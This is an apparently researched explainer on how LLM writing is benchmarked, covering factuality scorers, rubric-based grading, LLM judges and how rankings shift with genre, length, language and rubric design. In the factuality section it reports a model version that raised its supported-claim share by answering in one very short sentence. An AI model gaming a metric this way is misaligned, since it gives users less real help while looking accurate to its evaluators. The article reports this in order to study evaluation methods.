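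*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to FActScore, a 2023 system that worked only on biographies. SAFE, a 2024 successor, handles other subjects. It rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone ("it would cost" becomes "the wall would cost") and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's developers objected that this last step also removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account.

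Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare an ordinary model with five versions trained to be more accurate. On biographies, the highest share supported went to a version that had learned to answer in one very short sentence. It averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, against 12 for the ordinary model. Testers guard against this with a second figure, recall, which measures how much a text tells the reader. They choose a target number of supported claims, *K*, and calculate:

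recall = the smaller of 1 and *S* / *K*

With a target of 20, the terse version scored 0.02 and the ordinary model 0.47.

Other problems are harder to fix. About two fifths of the long responses contained true claims that had nothing to do with the question, and VeriScore counted these toward the score. When the researchers scored the same responses twice, the software produced an identical list of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points and changed the order of the models. This change of source affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

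Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A low score can therefore mean that the model made things up or that the search failed to find the evidence.

Accuracy also varies with where the facts come from. The FACTS Leaderboard (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, 2025) tests four situations and averages the results. Two 2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, have almost the same average.

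| Accuracy (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from a supplied document | 62.1 | 36.2 |
| Answering from memory | 30.6 | 57.1 |
| Answering with web search | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Answering questions about images | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| Average | 51.3 | 52.0 |

Someone who needed summaries of reports would have done far better with Claude, and someone who wanted answers to trivia without a search engine would have done far better with o3. The average puts o3 slightly ahead and doesn't show either of these differences.

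### Instruction following

Some instructions leave little room for opinion. A program can count words or lines, check that a required phrase appears and confirm that the response is in the right format. Models can fail these checks. On ConStory-Bench, where the prompts asked for at least 8,000 words, xAI's Grok 4 averaged only 2,765.

Even a word count depends on how the program splits the text. Summary A has exactly 40 words when split at spaces, but 42 when also split at punctuation, because "1.2" and "2.4" each become two words. The higher count puts A over the limit. The tester should choose the splitting rule before anyone sees the results.

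The flood brief also asked for a neutral tone, which a person has to judge. "A small price for dry feet" is an argument for the wall, but no simple program would notice. The Rita Mae Brown imitation has a similar fault. Its brief asked for a story about going from high school to college, and a program that searched for the word "college" would pass the response, even though the story continues until the narrator has a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife.

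A response can also pass every check without being well written. Surge gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon, which a bad poem can meet in full. Checkable instructions are attractive because they are easy to score and the scores are repeatable, but a benchmark made only of them would measure instruction-following more than writing quality.

### Judgment

Surge's judges score implicit intent, meaning what a reader wants but the brief doesn't state. One of Surge's briefs asks for a text message from an angry mother to her partner. One response met the literal request but failed on implicit intent, because it read like an FAQ page and explained to the partner that Mark was a friend of his, which he would already know.

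To assess answers in professional work, evaluators usually have experts write down in advance what a good answer would contain. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance to write 1,100 tasks based on their own work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion is a true-or-false statement about the response, with a weight from −10 to 10. The expert first decides how important the criterion is and then picks a number, from 8 to 10 if the answer would fail without it and from 1 to 3 if it is an optional extra. One task asks how a bank can stay above its required level of liquid assets during a market shock without forced sales. Its rubric gives 10 points for naming at least three numerical warning signs and 7 for recommending borrowing arranged beforehand.

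A rubric can use negative weights to take points off for irrelevant material, such as a discussion of an unrelated section of the US tax code. Other categories cover what the client needs but may not have asked for. "Supplemental insight" covers relevant exceptions and extra steps, and "handling uncertainty" covers stating assumptions or asking about missing facts.

An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and software calculates the score:

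score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A rubric for the flood summary might give 10 points for the right cost, 8 for mentioning Mill Lane, 6 for the 340 homes and 3 for the building time, and take off 5 for arguing for or against the wall. B would earn all 27 points, for a score of 1. A would earn 6 + 3 − 5, or 4 out of 27, for a score of about 0.15. The weights affect the size of the gap, but A would lose under almost any weights a councilor might pick.

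Separate experts reviewed the rubrics and found 93.9% of the criteria justified, but this doesn't show that the lists are complete. The guidelines also require criteria that most readers would agree on, which makes grading consistent but tends to exclude tact and emphasis, where good professionals differ. The score also doesn't account for how long an answer takes to read. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same on the finance tasks, although Claude's answers were much longer.

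The category scores show that good judgment and instruction following don't always go together. GPT-5 led on handling uncertainty and practical usefulness in both fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on instruction following, though it was not among the top four overall.

### A legal exam marked twice

PRBench's LLM judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.59, corrected for chance). But the judge only had to decide whether a response met one narrow criterion at a time. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for an LLM judge given a much broader task.

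Karp and colleagues entered three models in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. In the written part, a candidate receives the facts of a case and has two hours to write a ruling. Human candidates work from memory, but the models could search a database of laws, commentary and earlier rulings. The official examining committee marked the models' rulings by its usual standards, with up to 90 points for legal substance and 10 for language and style. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same rulings, giving it a correct legal analysis for comparison and criteria from the official documents.

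| | Substance (of 90), committee | Substance, GPT-4o | Language (of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

To pass, a candidate needed at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three models scored below 50 and made fundamental errors. GPT-4o's marks put all three far above 50, with Claude first instead of GPT-4.1.

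The widest gap was in the scores for the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The committee gave all three rulings 0, and GPT-4o gave all three 28. The rulings cited articles of law that do not exist or applied real ones to the wrong question, and GPT-4.1 raised a legal problem that was not in the case. Karp and colleagues report that the rulings at first looked like valid legal documents even to the committee, which found the faults only on closer reading.

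GPT-4o's marks for language look much closer to the committee's, at least for the rulings by GPT-4.1 and Claude. But GPT-4o gave all three rulings the same marks on every part of language and style, even though the committee found Bielik's too terse to understand and lacking in legal terms. It may have matched the committee on the other two only because they happened to deserve about 8. The study is better evidence that GPT-4o missed the legal errors than that it could grade the prose.

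Three rulings on one case are a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee probably also knew that it was marking machines, which could have made it stricter. But citing an article that does not exist is an error whether a person or a machine does it. The failure was one of judgment in choosing and applying the right law, not simply an inability to read the case. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates and fees with about 98% accuracy.

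### Trade-offs and thresholds

Improving one quality can make another worse. The floorboards are the most vivid detail in summary A, but the model made them up. Replacing them with "the river has flooded the town" would make the summary more accurate but duller. Summary B uses 35 of its 40 allowed words, so adding a sentence about the three earlier floods would mean cutting something else, and councilors could reasonably disagree about what to cut.

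Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off between completeness and accuracy on their image questions. Human annotators listed the essential facts for each answer, and a response counted as accurate only if it covered them all and contradicted no known facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5 covered them less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). Their overall accuracy was close, at 46.1% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5. Readers might prefer Gemini's fuller answers if they can check the details, and GPT-5's less error-prone ones otherwise.

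Some qualities work better as thresholds that a response has to meet before anything else counts. In the Polish exam, for example, good prose could not have made up for breaking the rule on fundamental errors. According to *Thomson* (2026), the supplied-document part of FACTS also requires a response to address the request before the judges check whether it stays within the document. Without this requirement, a model could score well by saying almost nothing.

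PRBench has no such threshold. Its guidelines reserve weights of −8 to −10 for errors that make a response fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical, but the formula only subtracts them. If a rubric offers 100 points, a response that earns them all and makes one −10 error still scores 0.9. That score overstates the value of the advice to a client who acts on the error.

Thresholds can also be too strict. In the FACTS image test, one description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it called the artist's black signature white. Rejecting summary A over the cost of the wall is much easier to defend, because the council has to decide whether to spend the money.

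## How results change with the kind of writing

A model that writes good stories usually writes good reports too, but the best model for stories is often not the best for reports, letters or contracts. Surge AI's judges, for example, preferred GPT-5.2's emails and marketing copy to its creative work. Whether such differences change a ranking depends on how large they are compared with the gaps in overall ability between models, and a standard statistical method can separate the two.

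### Splitting a score into parts

The method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + task effect + model-by-task effect + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average score is above or below the overall average, and the task effect is the same difference for a kind of writing. The model-by-task effect is how much better or worse a model does on one kind of writing than the overall average, the model effect and the task effect predict. Noise is the part of a score that would change on another try, for example because the model happened to write an unusually good draft.

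The editor's invented marks for models A and B show how this works. Averaging the two criteria gives each piece a single mark.

| | Condolence note | Flood summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.75 |
| Model B | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| Average | 7.75 | 7.25 | 7.5 |

A's model effect and the task effect for notes are both +0.25, so the expected score for A's note is 7.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 8. It scored 8.5, which leaves a model-by-task effect of +0.5. A's summary was expected to score 7.5 but scored 7, so its model-by-task effect is −0.5. B's effects are the reverse, −0.5 for the note and +0.5 for the summary.

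Subtracting B's score from A's on the same task gives:

A's lead = difference in model effects + difference in model-by-task effects + difference in noise

The task effect drops out because it is the same for both models, so the order would not change even if summaries were twice as hard as notes. On the flood summary, A's lead is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so B wins. Without model-by-task effects, A would have won both tasks by half a point. Noise aside, the model with lower overall ability wins a task only when the model-by-task effects favor it by more than the gap in overall ability.

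One note and one summary can't show whether A is better at notes or just wrote a good one this time, so the tester needs several briefs of each kind. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, used this design with 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12. Each pupil had twelve texts to write: three persuasive letters, three argumentative essays, three adventure stories and three personal stories. Only 10% of the variance in the scores (a standard measure of spread) came from the pupils' general writing skill. The researchers concluded that judging general skill requires at least three texts in each of four genres and two raters for each text. They also cite a review of earlier studies in which the person-by-task effect made up about a quarter of the variance.

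Models may be more consistent across tasks than schoolchildren. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed tests of AI agents, models that carry out jobs in several steps. Changes in the models' relative performance from task to task made up at most 0.4% of the variance. But the analysis counted differences between whole benchmarks separately, and its tasks weren't writing tasks.

### From stories to contracts

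Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, tested ten models on 1,302 Chinese briefs covering twelve genres. They started from texts by human writers and worked backwards to a brief that each text would answer. LLM judges did the scoring. As a check, 36 people with writing backgrounds rated responses to 221 of the briefs, and the models' average scores from the people and the judges had a correlation of 0.93. The models are from 2024 and early 2025. Their places in four of the genres were:

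| Model | Fiction | Letters | Reports | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Doubao-pro | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

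The rank correlation between fiction and letters is 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fiction and reports and only 0.41 for fiction and contracts. Someone who chose GPT-4o for contracts because it came second in fiction would have picked the ninth-best of ten. DeepSeek-R1 would have been a good choice for any of the four. The order for letters is the least reliable, because only 0.13 points separate second place from eighth.

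When the scores for all twelve genres are split in the same way as the editor's marks, differences between models account for about 44% of the variance and differences between genres for about 41%. The remaining 15% is the model-by-task effect together with noise. The 44% share for general skill is much larger than the Dutch pupils' 10%, but the comparison favors the models because each of their scores is an average over many texts.

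The 15%, about 0.2 points for a typical score, matters most for models whose scores are close. DeepSeek-R1's average is almost 1.3 points above Llama's, and it wins in every genre. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Doubao-pro are all within 0.1 points of one another, so their order depends mostly on which genre the tester picks.

Essays show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For *ESSAYBENCH*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 728 Chinese essay prompts from chatbot users and school exams, and had GPT-4o score essays by 15 models out of 100. On prompts that gave only a genre and a topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on narrative essays (75.7 to 71.2) but lower on expository essays, which explain a subject (77.5 to 80.4). Each genre had its own six scoring criteria, so the reversal could come from the criteria as well as the writing.

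### How much the brief supplies

Prompts for the same genre can leave very different amounts of work to the model. In HoWToBench's completion tasks, the model fills in paragraphs removed from a finished text. In guided tasks it expands an outline, and in open tasks it writes from a genre, a topic and a one-sentence summary.

| Score | Completion | Guided | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.60 | 5.61 | 5.36 |
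| o3-mini | 6.16 | 5.80 | 5.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.10 | 6.15 | 6.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55 | 5.76 | 5.43 |

GPT-4o came first on completion but fourth on both guided and open writing. Its score was 15% lower on guided writing than on completion and 18.8% lower on open writing, while DeepSeek-R1's score hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o is good at matching existing text but weaker at planning new text.

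However, the three sets of briefs also differ in genre and length. All the completion briefs are for creative genres, while the guided and open sets also include contracts, reports and other practical documents, at which GPT-4o did badly. The missing passages in the completion briefs are also short, averaging 431 Chinese characters in the original texts, compared with more than 1,300 for the guided and open tasks. So some of GPT-4o's fall may be due to genre or length. The type of brief also affects comparisons between genres, since GPT-4o's high place in fiction comes partly from completion briefs, and contracts had none.

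Gao and colleagues conclude that models write better when a prompt adds requirements, such as a length, an audience or an example to include, but their scores support this for only two of the four genres. With extra requirements, all 15 models scored higher on argumentative essays and 12 scored higher on expository essays. On narrative and descriptive essays, 12 models scored lower in each genre. Requirements may give an argument a useful structure but get in the way of a story. The two sets also contain different prompts, so the story prompts with extra requirements may simply have been harder.

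### Sources, summaries and newer models

Results for late-2026 models also change with the task, particularly when the writing has to stay faithful to a source. Fronset's *Style Comes Cheap; Faithful Long-Form Writing Is Where LLMs Diverge* reports scores out of 10 from November 2026 and ranks the models separately for each task. Fronset sells a service that sends each request to a suitable model, so it has a commercial reason to find that no model is best at everything.

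| Job | First place | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a writer's voice | GPT-6.2 Astra, 9.77 | 9.02 |
| Titles for publications | GPT-6.2 Astra, 9.19 | 8.48 |
| Analysis that keeps its references intact | Grok 4.7, 9.31 | 8.16 |
| Executive summaries of reports | GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.64 | 8.07 |
| Claims based on supplied evidence | GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.92 | 7.97 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third of 36 models on analysis with references but 25th of 32 on voice profiles. Its voice score of 8.28, give or take 0.42, is clearly below the median. Grok 4.7 came first on analysis with references but 18th on claims based on evidence, although both tasks require the model to stick to its sources. Its 18th place is uncertain because the margin of error on its score reaches past the median, though not close to GPT-6.2 Sol's score.

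Fronset also argues from the lower medians that faithful writing is harder for models than style, but a stricter rubric would lower the medians too. The changes in rank are better evidence that results depend on the kind of writing, because a rubric that lowers every model's score need not change the ranking.

Rankings can also differ between summaries and freer writing. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes scores for four commercial models on HelloBench, a test of long responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of the four on what the test calls heuristic writing, with 95.8, but last on summaries, with 74.7. The other three scored between 82.4 and 85.6 on summaries.

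### One model first in every domain

The best evidence against this comes from WritingBench. Its original version, by Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), has 1,239 briefs in six broad domains and 100 narrower ones, such as white papers and tender proposals. Two LLMs drafted the briefs, 30 annotators collected source documents for them, and five experts revised the results. Some briefs are a few dozen words long, while others come with long financial or legal documents. For the main results, one LLM trained as a judge scored every response from 1 to 10.

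| Domain | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-Max | ChatGPT-4o | LongWriter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and engineering | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Finance and business | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Politics and law | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Literature and art | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Education | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Advertising and marketing | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

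DeepSeek-R1 was first or tied for first among all 16 models in every domain. In the table's only clear reversal, LongWriter, a model trained to write long texts, scored 0.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on finance but 0.4 points lower on advertising.

Later tables have new leaders, but one model still leads in every domain. In a table in *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 leads all six domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads all six among the four commercial models that Zhang and colleagues compared.

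One explanation is that writing skill is mostly general. A model that can follow a complicated brief, organize its material and write clear sentences will do so in an advertisement or a legal opinion. Another explanation is that the same judge scores by the same criteria in every domain. If it gives high scores to thorough answers with plenty of headings, a model that writes them will win in all six domains, even if a novelist and a lawyer would each have preferred a different model.

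A change of judge partly tests whether WritingBench's ranking depends on the judge. For the published version, Wu and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 briefs and trained a new judge on about 155,000 marks by Claude 3.7. Twelve models, not counting the researchers' own, appear under the same name in both tables. The new judge gave all twelve lower scores, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. DeepSeek-R1 lost first place to Claude 3.7, which had not been in the original table. The new judge may favor Claude 3.7 because it learned from that model's marks, but a quirk of one judge can't explain the order of the other models.

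Both judges learned from LLMs' marks, though, so they may favor the same qualities. A training experiment by Wu and colleagues makes this more plausible. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had scored 4.42, on 12,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses selected by their judge. Its score rose to 7.39, ahead of GPT-4o's 6.81, with gains of about three points in every domain. The model probably learned a way of answering that the judge rewards in every domain, since 12,000 examples are unlikely to have made it better than GPT-4o at law, marketing and fiction alike. Some of what it learned may be good writing, because readers also like complete, well-organized answers.

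Five annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 briefs, and the original judge agreed with 83% of their verdicts. But the pairs came from randomly chosen models, many of them far apart in ability. A judge can do well on such pairs and still be unable to tell whether the best model at legal writing is also the best at fiction.

More briefs wouldn't settle the question either. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), adding test items reduces the errors that vary from item to item, but not the effect of the scoring method. A better test would have lawyers grade the legal texts and fiction editors grade the stories.

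General skill probably explains why strong models beat weak ones in every domain, as they do in most HoWToBench genres. A single judge's taste could still hide differences among the top models.

### The mix of briefs

An average over several kinds of writing depends on how many briefs of each kind the tester includes. With two kinds, and *p* as the share of literary briefs:

average = *p* × literature score + (1 − *p*) × business score

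Ren and colleagues report WritingBench scores out of 100 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and LongWriter-Zero, a newer model than LongWriter. Claude scores higher for literature (79.4 to 76.1), but LongWriter-Zero scores higher for finance and business (80.3 to 77.9).

| Mix of briefs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LongWriter-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 80% literature, 20% business | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| 50% literature, 50% business | 78.7 | 78.2 |
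| 20% literature, 80% business | 78.2 | 79.5 |

In the published version of WritingBench, LongWriter-Zero scores 80.3 and the other model scores 78.5. LongWriter-Zero leads in every domain except literature, which supplies 183 of the 1,000 briefs. If literature supplied more than about 42% of the briefs, the other model would rank higher.

Some pairs of models keep their order however the domains are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all six domains of the original table, so it wins under any mix of them. Checking whether one model leads in every domain quickly shows whether the mix matters for a particular pair.

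No single mix of writing tasks suits everyone. A tester could copy the requests that people send to a public chatbot, but a law firm sends very different ones. Using the same number of tasks for each domain is also a judgment about importance, because it gives advertising as much weight as law. The best mix for a buyer matches the buyer's own work, and someone who needs only one kind of writing can ignore the average.

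Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of request. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* explains that people want to know which model is best for a specific use. Arena also offers rankings by occupation. A single category can still mix several kinds of writing. "Creative writing" may contain wedding poems, film scripts and fan fiction, so a model could lead the category without being the best at any of them.

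### Length and language

Even within a single genre, the ranking of models can change with the length of the piece. In the original WritingBench tests, most models wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens (a little over 2,000 English words). Only Qwen-Max and LongWriter could write much more without trouble, and smaller models tended to repeat themselves. A test that asked only for 500-word pieces would have missed this advantage. Current models can write much longer texts, so the 3,000-token limit is out of date, but a test of short pieces still can't show which models keep a long one coherent.

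The published version of WritingBench scores length separately on the 222 briefs that specify a length. LongWriter and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same overall, at 6.27 and 6.21, but on the length criteria LongWriter scored 6.8 and Gemini 6.0. The amount of source material mattered much less, and most of the best models did about as well with a lot of it as with a little.

In HoWToBench's guided tasks, responses to longer inputs tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.44. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't turn extra information into better writing, but it could also be that longer outlines belong to more difficult pieces. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to give the models a short and a long outline for the same piece.

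Results also change with language, and a benchmark in one language is weak evidence about another. HoWToBench and ESSAYBENCH are both in Chinese, so GPT-4o's poor contracts there don't tell us much about its English ones. The published WritingBench has 445 Chinese briefs and 555 English ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.0 in Chinese and 7.5 in English, while Claude 3.7 with reasoning scored 7.9 in both. Llama 3.3 70B scored one point lower in Chinese than in English. The briefs in the two languages aren't translations of each other, so some of these gaps may come from the subject matter. Taken at face value, the scores put DeepSeek-R1 narrowly ahead in Chinese and Claude well ahead in English, and DeepSeek-R1 would come first overall only if more than about 80% of the briefs were in Chinese.

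## How criteria are chosen and what a different rubric does

WritingBench gives its judge a new list of criteria for every brief, while many other tests use the same list for every task. The list defines what counts as good, so changing it can reverse the ranking of two texts. For example, flood summary A would beat B on a list of clarity and rhythm but lose on one that includes whether the summary states the cost of the wall. Evaluators get their criteria in several ways, and experiments since early 2025 have compared some of these methods.

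### Where the criteria come from

The simplest method is to score every piece on the same fixed list of criteria. LongBench-Write, a test of long responses, uses relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. Anyone can inspect a list this short, and a mark for clarity means roughly the same thing on a letter as on a report. But general criteria miss whatever is particular to a brief. Wu and colleagues give the example of a request for four advertising lines for a pet-grooming salon, each with its own word limits. Gemini 1.5 Pro's main slogan, "Pamper Your Pet, Delight Your Heart," had six words instead of the required 10 to 15, and its other three lines were also too short. All four could still score well on clarity and reading experience.

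An evaluator can instead ask specialists to write a separate list of criteria for each genre or field. A lawyer will think of things to check in a contract that a general list leaves out. Scores remain comparable within the genre, and other specialists can review a few dozen criteria in an afternoon. But one list fits a whole genre only if the genre is narrow.

Writing a separate list of criteria for each brief avoids that problem. Experts can write the lists, as they did for PRBench's legal and financial tasks, but every new brief takes more of their time. WritingBench saves that time by having an LLM write five criteria per brief. For 1,000 briefs that makes 5,000 criteria, which few people who consult the ranking will read. Some lists will be stricter than others, so a 7 on one brief may not equal a 7 on another. The lists may also be less varied than they look, because the LLM is instructed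 to cover relevance, coherence, depth, specificity and adherence to the brief. If it follows those instructions closely, it could include depth as a criterion even for a greeting card.

Generated lists can go wrong in other ways. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Writer-R1* that including two versions of the same criterion gives that quality extra weight, and that a vague criterion leaves the decision to the grader. In their method, an LLM proposes 15 to 20 criteria for a brief, merges the ones that overlap until 5 to 8 remain, and then describes what earns each score.

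Evaluators can also derive criteria from people's choices, by collecting pairwise comparisons and listing what the preferred texts have in common. This can uncover qualities nobody thought to write down, but it can also turn readers' bad habits into rules. In JudgmentBench, the legal experiment that compared rubrics with pairwise choices, Yang and colleagues tried to predict attorneys' choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. The predictions scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so criteria drawn from those choices might well reward headings.

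Finally, a grader can give one overall verdict without a list of criteria, as Arena's voters do. This lets the grader consider qualities that a rubric's author might have forgotten, but the verdict comes without reasons. Rubric scores don't always provide reasons either, because graders are prone to the *halo effect*, in which their overall impression of a text influences scores that should be separate, so ten scores may reflect a single opinion.

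### Three lists against human readers

In early 2025, Wu and colleagues compared three of these methods on the 300 pairs of responses that their five annotators had judged. The briefs covered all 100 of WritingBench's narrower domains, and the annotators could declare a tie. Two LLM judges assessed the same responses using each kind of list. The percentages show how often each judge's preference matched the annotators'.

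| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list | 69% | 65% |
| Experts' list for each domain | 40% | 59% |
| LLM's list for each brief | 79% | 87% |

With 300 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about four to six points, so the lead of the per-brief lists is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of list also affects which judge looks better. ChatGPT-4o was slightly ahead with the fixed list, and Claude was clearly ahead with the other two.

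Surprisingly, the experts' lists did worst with both judges. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of briefs within each domain. Finance and business includes contracts, pitch decks, meeting minutes and recruitment, and literature and art includes poems, film reviews, game designs and greeting messages. A criterion such as financial insight is useful for judging an investment analysis but could lower the score of good meeting minutes. This variety would also explain why the fixed list did better than the experts' lists, since specialized criteria that suit some briefs very well are wrong for others, while general criteria are roughly right for most.

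The variety of briefs can't be the whole explanation, because the same expert lists gave 59% agreement when Claude was the judge and only 40% when ChatGPT-4o was. Perhaps Claude ignored criteria that didn't fit the brief and ChatGPT-4o applied them literally. Ties may also have mattered. Both responses may get the same mark on a criterion that is relevant to neither, and a tied score doesn't match an annotator who picked a winner. Ties could push agreement below 50% without the judge preferring the wrong response. The experts' lists may also have been less detailed than the LLM's, which described every two-point band on the scale.

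The experiment varied both who wrote the criteria and how broadly they applied, because the experts wrote for whole domains and the LLM wrote for single briefs. It is therefore good evidence against using one list for a whole domain, but poor evidence that experts write worse criteria than the LLM. A fairer comparison would have had both write criteria for the same briefs.

### More detail in the rubric

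*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, tested whether an LLM judge does better with a more detailed rubric. For the writing task, it used 235 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, which experts had already marked from 1 to 6.

The simplest of the researchers' five methods gave the judge the experts' own rubric in a single prompt. In "metaprompting," an LLM first rewrote the rubric with more explicit rules and examples. In "criteria decomposition," an LLM broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software adjusted their weights. In the fourth method, a tool called DSPy searched for the prompt that gave the smallest errors on LLM-written practice essays. In the last, the judge checked one required item at a time. This suits questions with a definite list of correct points, so the researchers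 used it on biology tasks and not on essays.

The table gives each judge's average distance from the experts' marks, as a percentage of the scale. Lower is better.

| Judge | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate criteria | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
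| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 13.7 |

The original rubric was the best or within 0.3 points of the best for every judge. Three administrative assistants who marked some of the same essays had an average error of 15.9. Breaking the rubric into criteria made every judge worse, though GPT-4.1 only slightly. DSPy did very badly with four of the five judges, and Dev and colleagues suspect it tuned the prompts too closely to the artificial practice essays.

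On 48 biology questions, checking items one at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5. GPT-4.1's error went from 12.0 to 14.4, a change well within the margin of error. Splitting a long list may help a weak judge keep track of it, but current judges are stronger than the models tested.

The original rubric also had an advantage, because the experts had used it to produce the marks that the judge's were compared with. Any rewriting was likely to move the judge's marks away from theirs, even if it improved the rubric in other ways. The result is also compatible with WritingBench's, because all 235 texts were argumentative essays and one list of criteria could fit them all, whereas WritingBench's briefs range from patents to song lyrics. Together, the two studies suggest that criteria should suit the task, but that extra detail adds little once they do.

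*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite change by taking material away from the judge. The benchmark has four tasks: filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, editing a draft and writing from scratch. The judge, GPT-5.2, normally receives a rubric, a list of traits and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. Thirty-six people with writing expertise rated nine models' responses to 200 briefs, 50 from each task. The researchers then measured how often GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on which of two responses was better, and repeated the test with parts of its instructions removed.

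| Judge's instructions | Filling a gap | Expanding | Editing | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

A reference text evidently helps much more than a description of qualities such as good pacing. Removing the rubric lowered performance by 10 to 20 percentage points, while removing the reference text lowered it by 16 to 36. On writing from scratch, GPT-5.2 did barely better than chance without a reference.

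A judge given a reference text may reward responses for resembling it. This is reasonable when the task is to restore a missing paragraph, but a condolence note can be excellent without resembling the reference. Feng and colleagues also designed their judge's instructions to include a reference, so the instructions may work unusually badly without one. WritingBench's judges matched human readers in 79% and 87% of cases without a reference, although many of its pairs were probably easier to judge. A reference seems most useful when the criteria are general and the responses are close in quality.

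### A rubric or a plain comparison

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics under conditions that should have favored rubrics. JudgmentBench's tasks come from the private collection of Harvey, a legal AI company, and include analyzing a court order and revising an indemnification clause. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria, with points off for errors and irrelevant material.

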